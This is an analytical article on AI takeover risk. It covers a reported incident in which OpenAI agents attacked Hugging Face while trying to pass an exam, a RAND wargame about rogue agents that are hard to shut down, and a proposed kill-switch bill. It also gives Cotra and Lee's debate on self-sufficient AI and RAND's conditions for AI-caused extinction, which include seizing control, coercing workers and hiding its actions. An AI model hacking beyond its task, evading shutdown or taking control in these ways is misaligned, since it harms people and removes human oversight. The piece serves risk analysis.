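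The July attack on Hugging Face is the best recent test of how people respond, although the agents were trying to pass an exam, not take over. Many people treated it as a warning, as Fortune did in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Others explained it away, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes one argument that the attack simply reflected the models' training data. Platformer also responds to a separate worry, that attributing intent to models excuses the people who built them. It argues that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that the attack demonstrated both the responsibility and the incomplete control. Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI's account also worked as a product demonstration, an example of what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", in which warnings about a technology advertise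 its power. People who have learned to discount such warnings may also discount one that is accurate.

In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about red flags inside the company that had preceded the attack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that the attorneys general also had enough public information before the attack to know the risk, and asks what makes people heed a warning.

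*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four exercises that explored how officials might react to a much larger incident. Current and former officials, along with policy analysts, played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin had taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants thought the United States should prepare to confront China in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China was responsible, but they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was, and the United States could hardly do both.

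One week later in the game, the organisers revealed that uncontrolled agents were responsible. Many participants thought an effective response might by then be almost impossible. They did not know which machines they could shut down and said the country had no plan for doing so. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world, so it is not evidence that real agents could spread that way. But it shows how people could see an attack clearly and still respond to the wrong attacker.

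There is also evidence that warnings lead to action. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that a Democratic and a Republican member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and that one of them, Ted Lieu, cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models or cut off customers on request or in a crisis. This would help against agents running in a company's own data centres but do little about copies on stolen hardware. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington within days of the disclosure to push for a speedy rollout of the model involved.

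An incident that killed nobody therefore led to a bill, which suggests that r is not negligible. But a bill falls far short of a response that would prevent every later attempt. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that any signals before a catastrophe will be partial or ambiguous, and argues for working out in advance how to interpret them. RAND's participants similarly asked for a way to identify the attacker quickly and a plan written before the crisis.

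### Chips, electricity and human labour

Even a successful takeover would leave AI dependent on power stations, mines and chip factories that people operate. On Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" for a set of AI systems that, together with its chips, robots and power supply, could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

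This is a very demanding standard. To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running. They might at first add copies by making their software more efficient, but to keep growing they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Cotra says AI clearly can't do this today, but she thinks it might be able to within five years and probably will be within ten.

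In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate that forecast. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and has covered robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, which could change quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also a long way behind, especially their hands, and that making them durable will be just as hard. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. Six years ago, he says,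 one company's delivery robots seemed ready to be everywhere, and they still aren't, although the company has grown a lot.

Knowledge is another obstacle. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because they badly need more chips, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. In terms of the calculation, she expects p to be above zero and the AI to be able to keep retrying. But fixing a chip factory by trial and error is slower than fixing a program, and the existing chips would be wearing out in the meantime.

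AI might stop needing human expertise before it stops needing human labor. Cotra raises the possibility that AI could direct unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. According to Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar arrangement, in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. This would partly make up for the shortage of good robots, provided that people did the work.

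### Taking control and surviving without people

Physical dependence is a strong argument against AI wiping out humanity in the near future. RAND's Michael Vermeer and two colleagues tested the claim that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they looked for ways AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate.

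They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, enough to revive the species, so the AI would have to hunt down isolated communities. A few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to produce them in secret. Vermeer considers extinction very hard to cause but not impossible.

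The RAND team found that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. AI lacks the last of these for now. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team wrote that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

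But an AI trying to survive could take control first and leave people alive to do the work. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI in control could take as long as it liked to become self-sufficient, or get some people to kill others. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

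This considerably weakens the argument from physical dependence. Dictators also depend on millions of people to grow food and run power stations, and many have stayed in power for decades. The workers could in principle bring the system down by all stopping work, but they would have to know who was really giving the orders, trust one another enough to act, and accept the consequences. Cutting electricity to data centres, for example, might also cut it to hospitals. But a dictator has soldiers and police who can enforce orders in person. An AI without robots would have to persuade or pay people to do that, and any of them could refuse or tell others what it was doing.

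The number of people an AI population needs therefore matters a great deal. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI. She thinks that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that far while people are still needed at all, because the work is spread across so many places. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be in Chile to do the rest. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole industry behind AI, count the people in it who can't be replaced, and track how that number changes.
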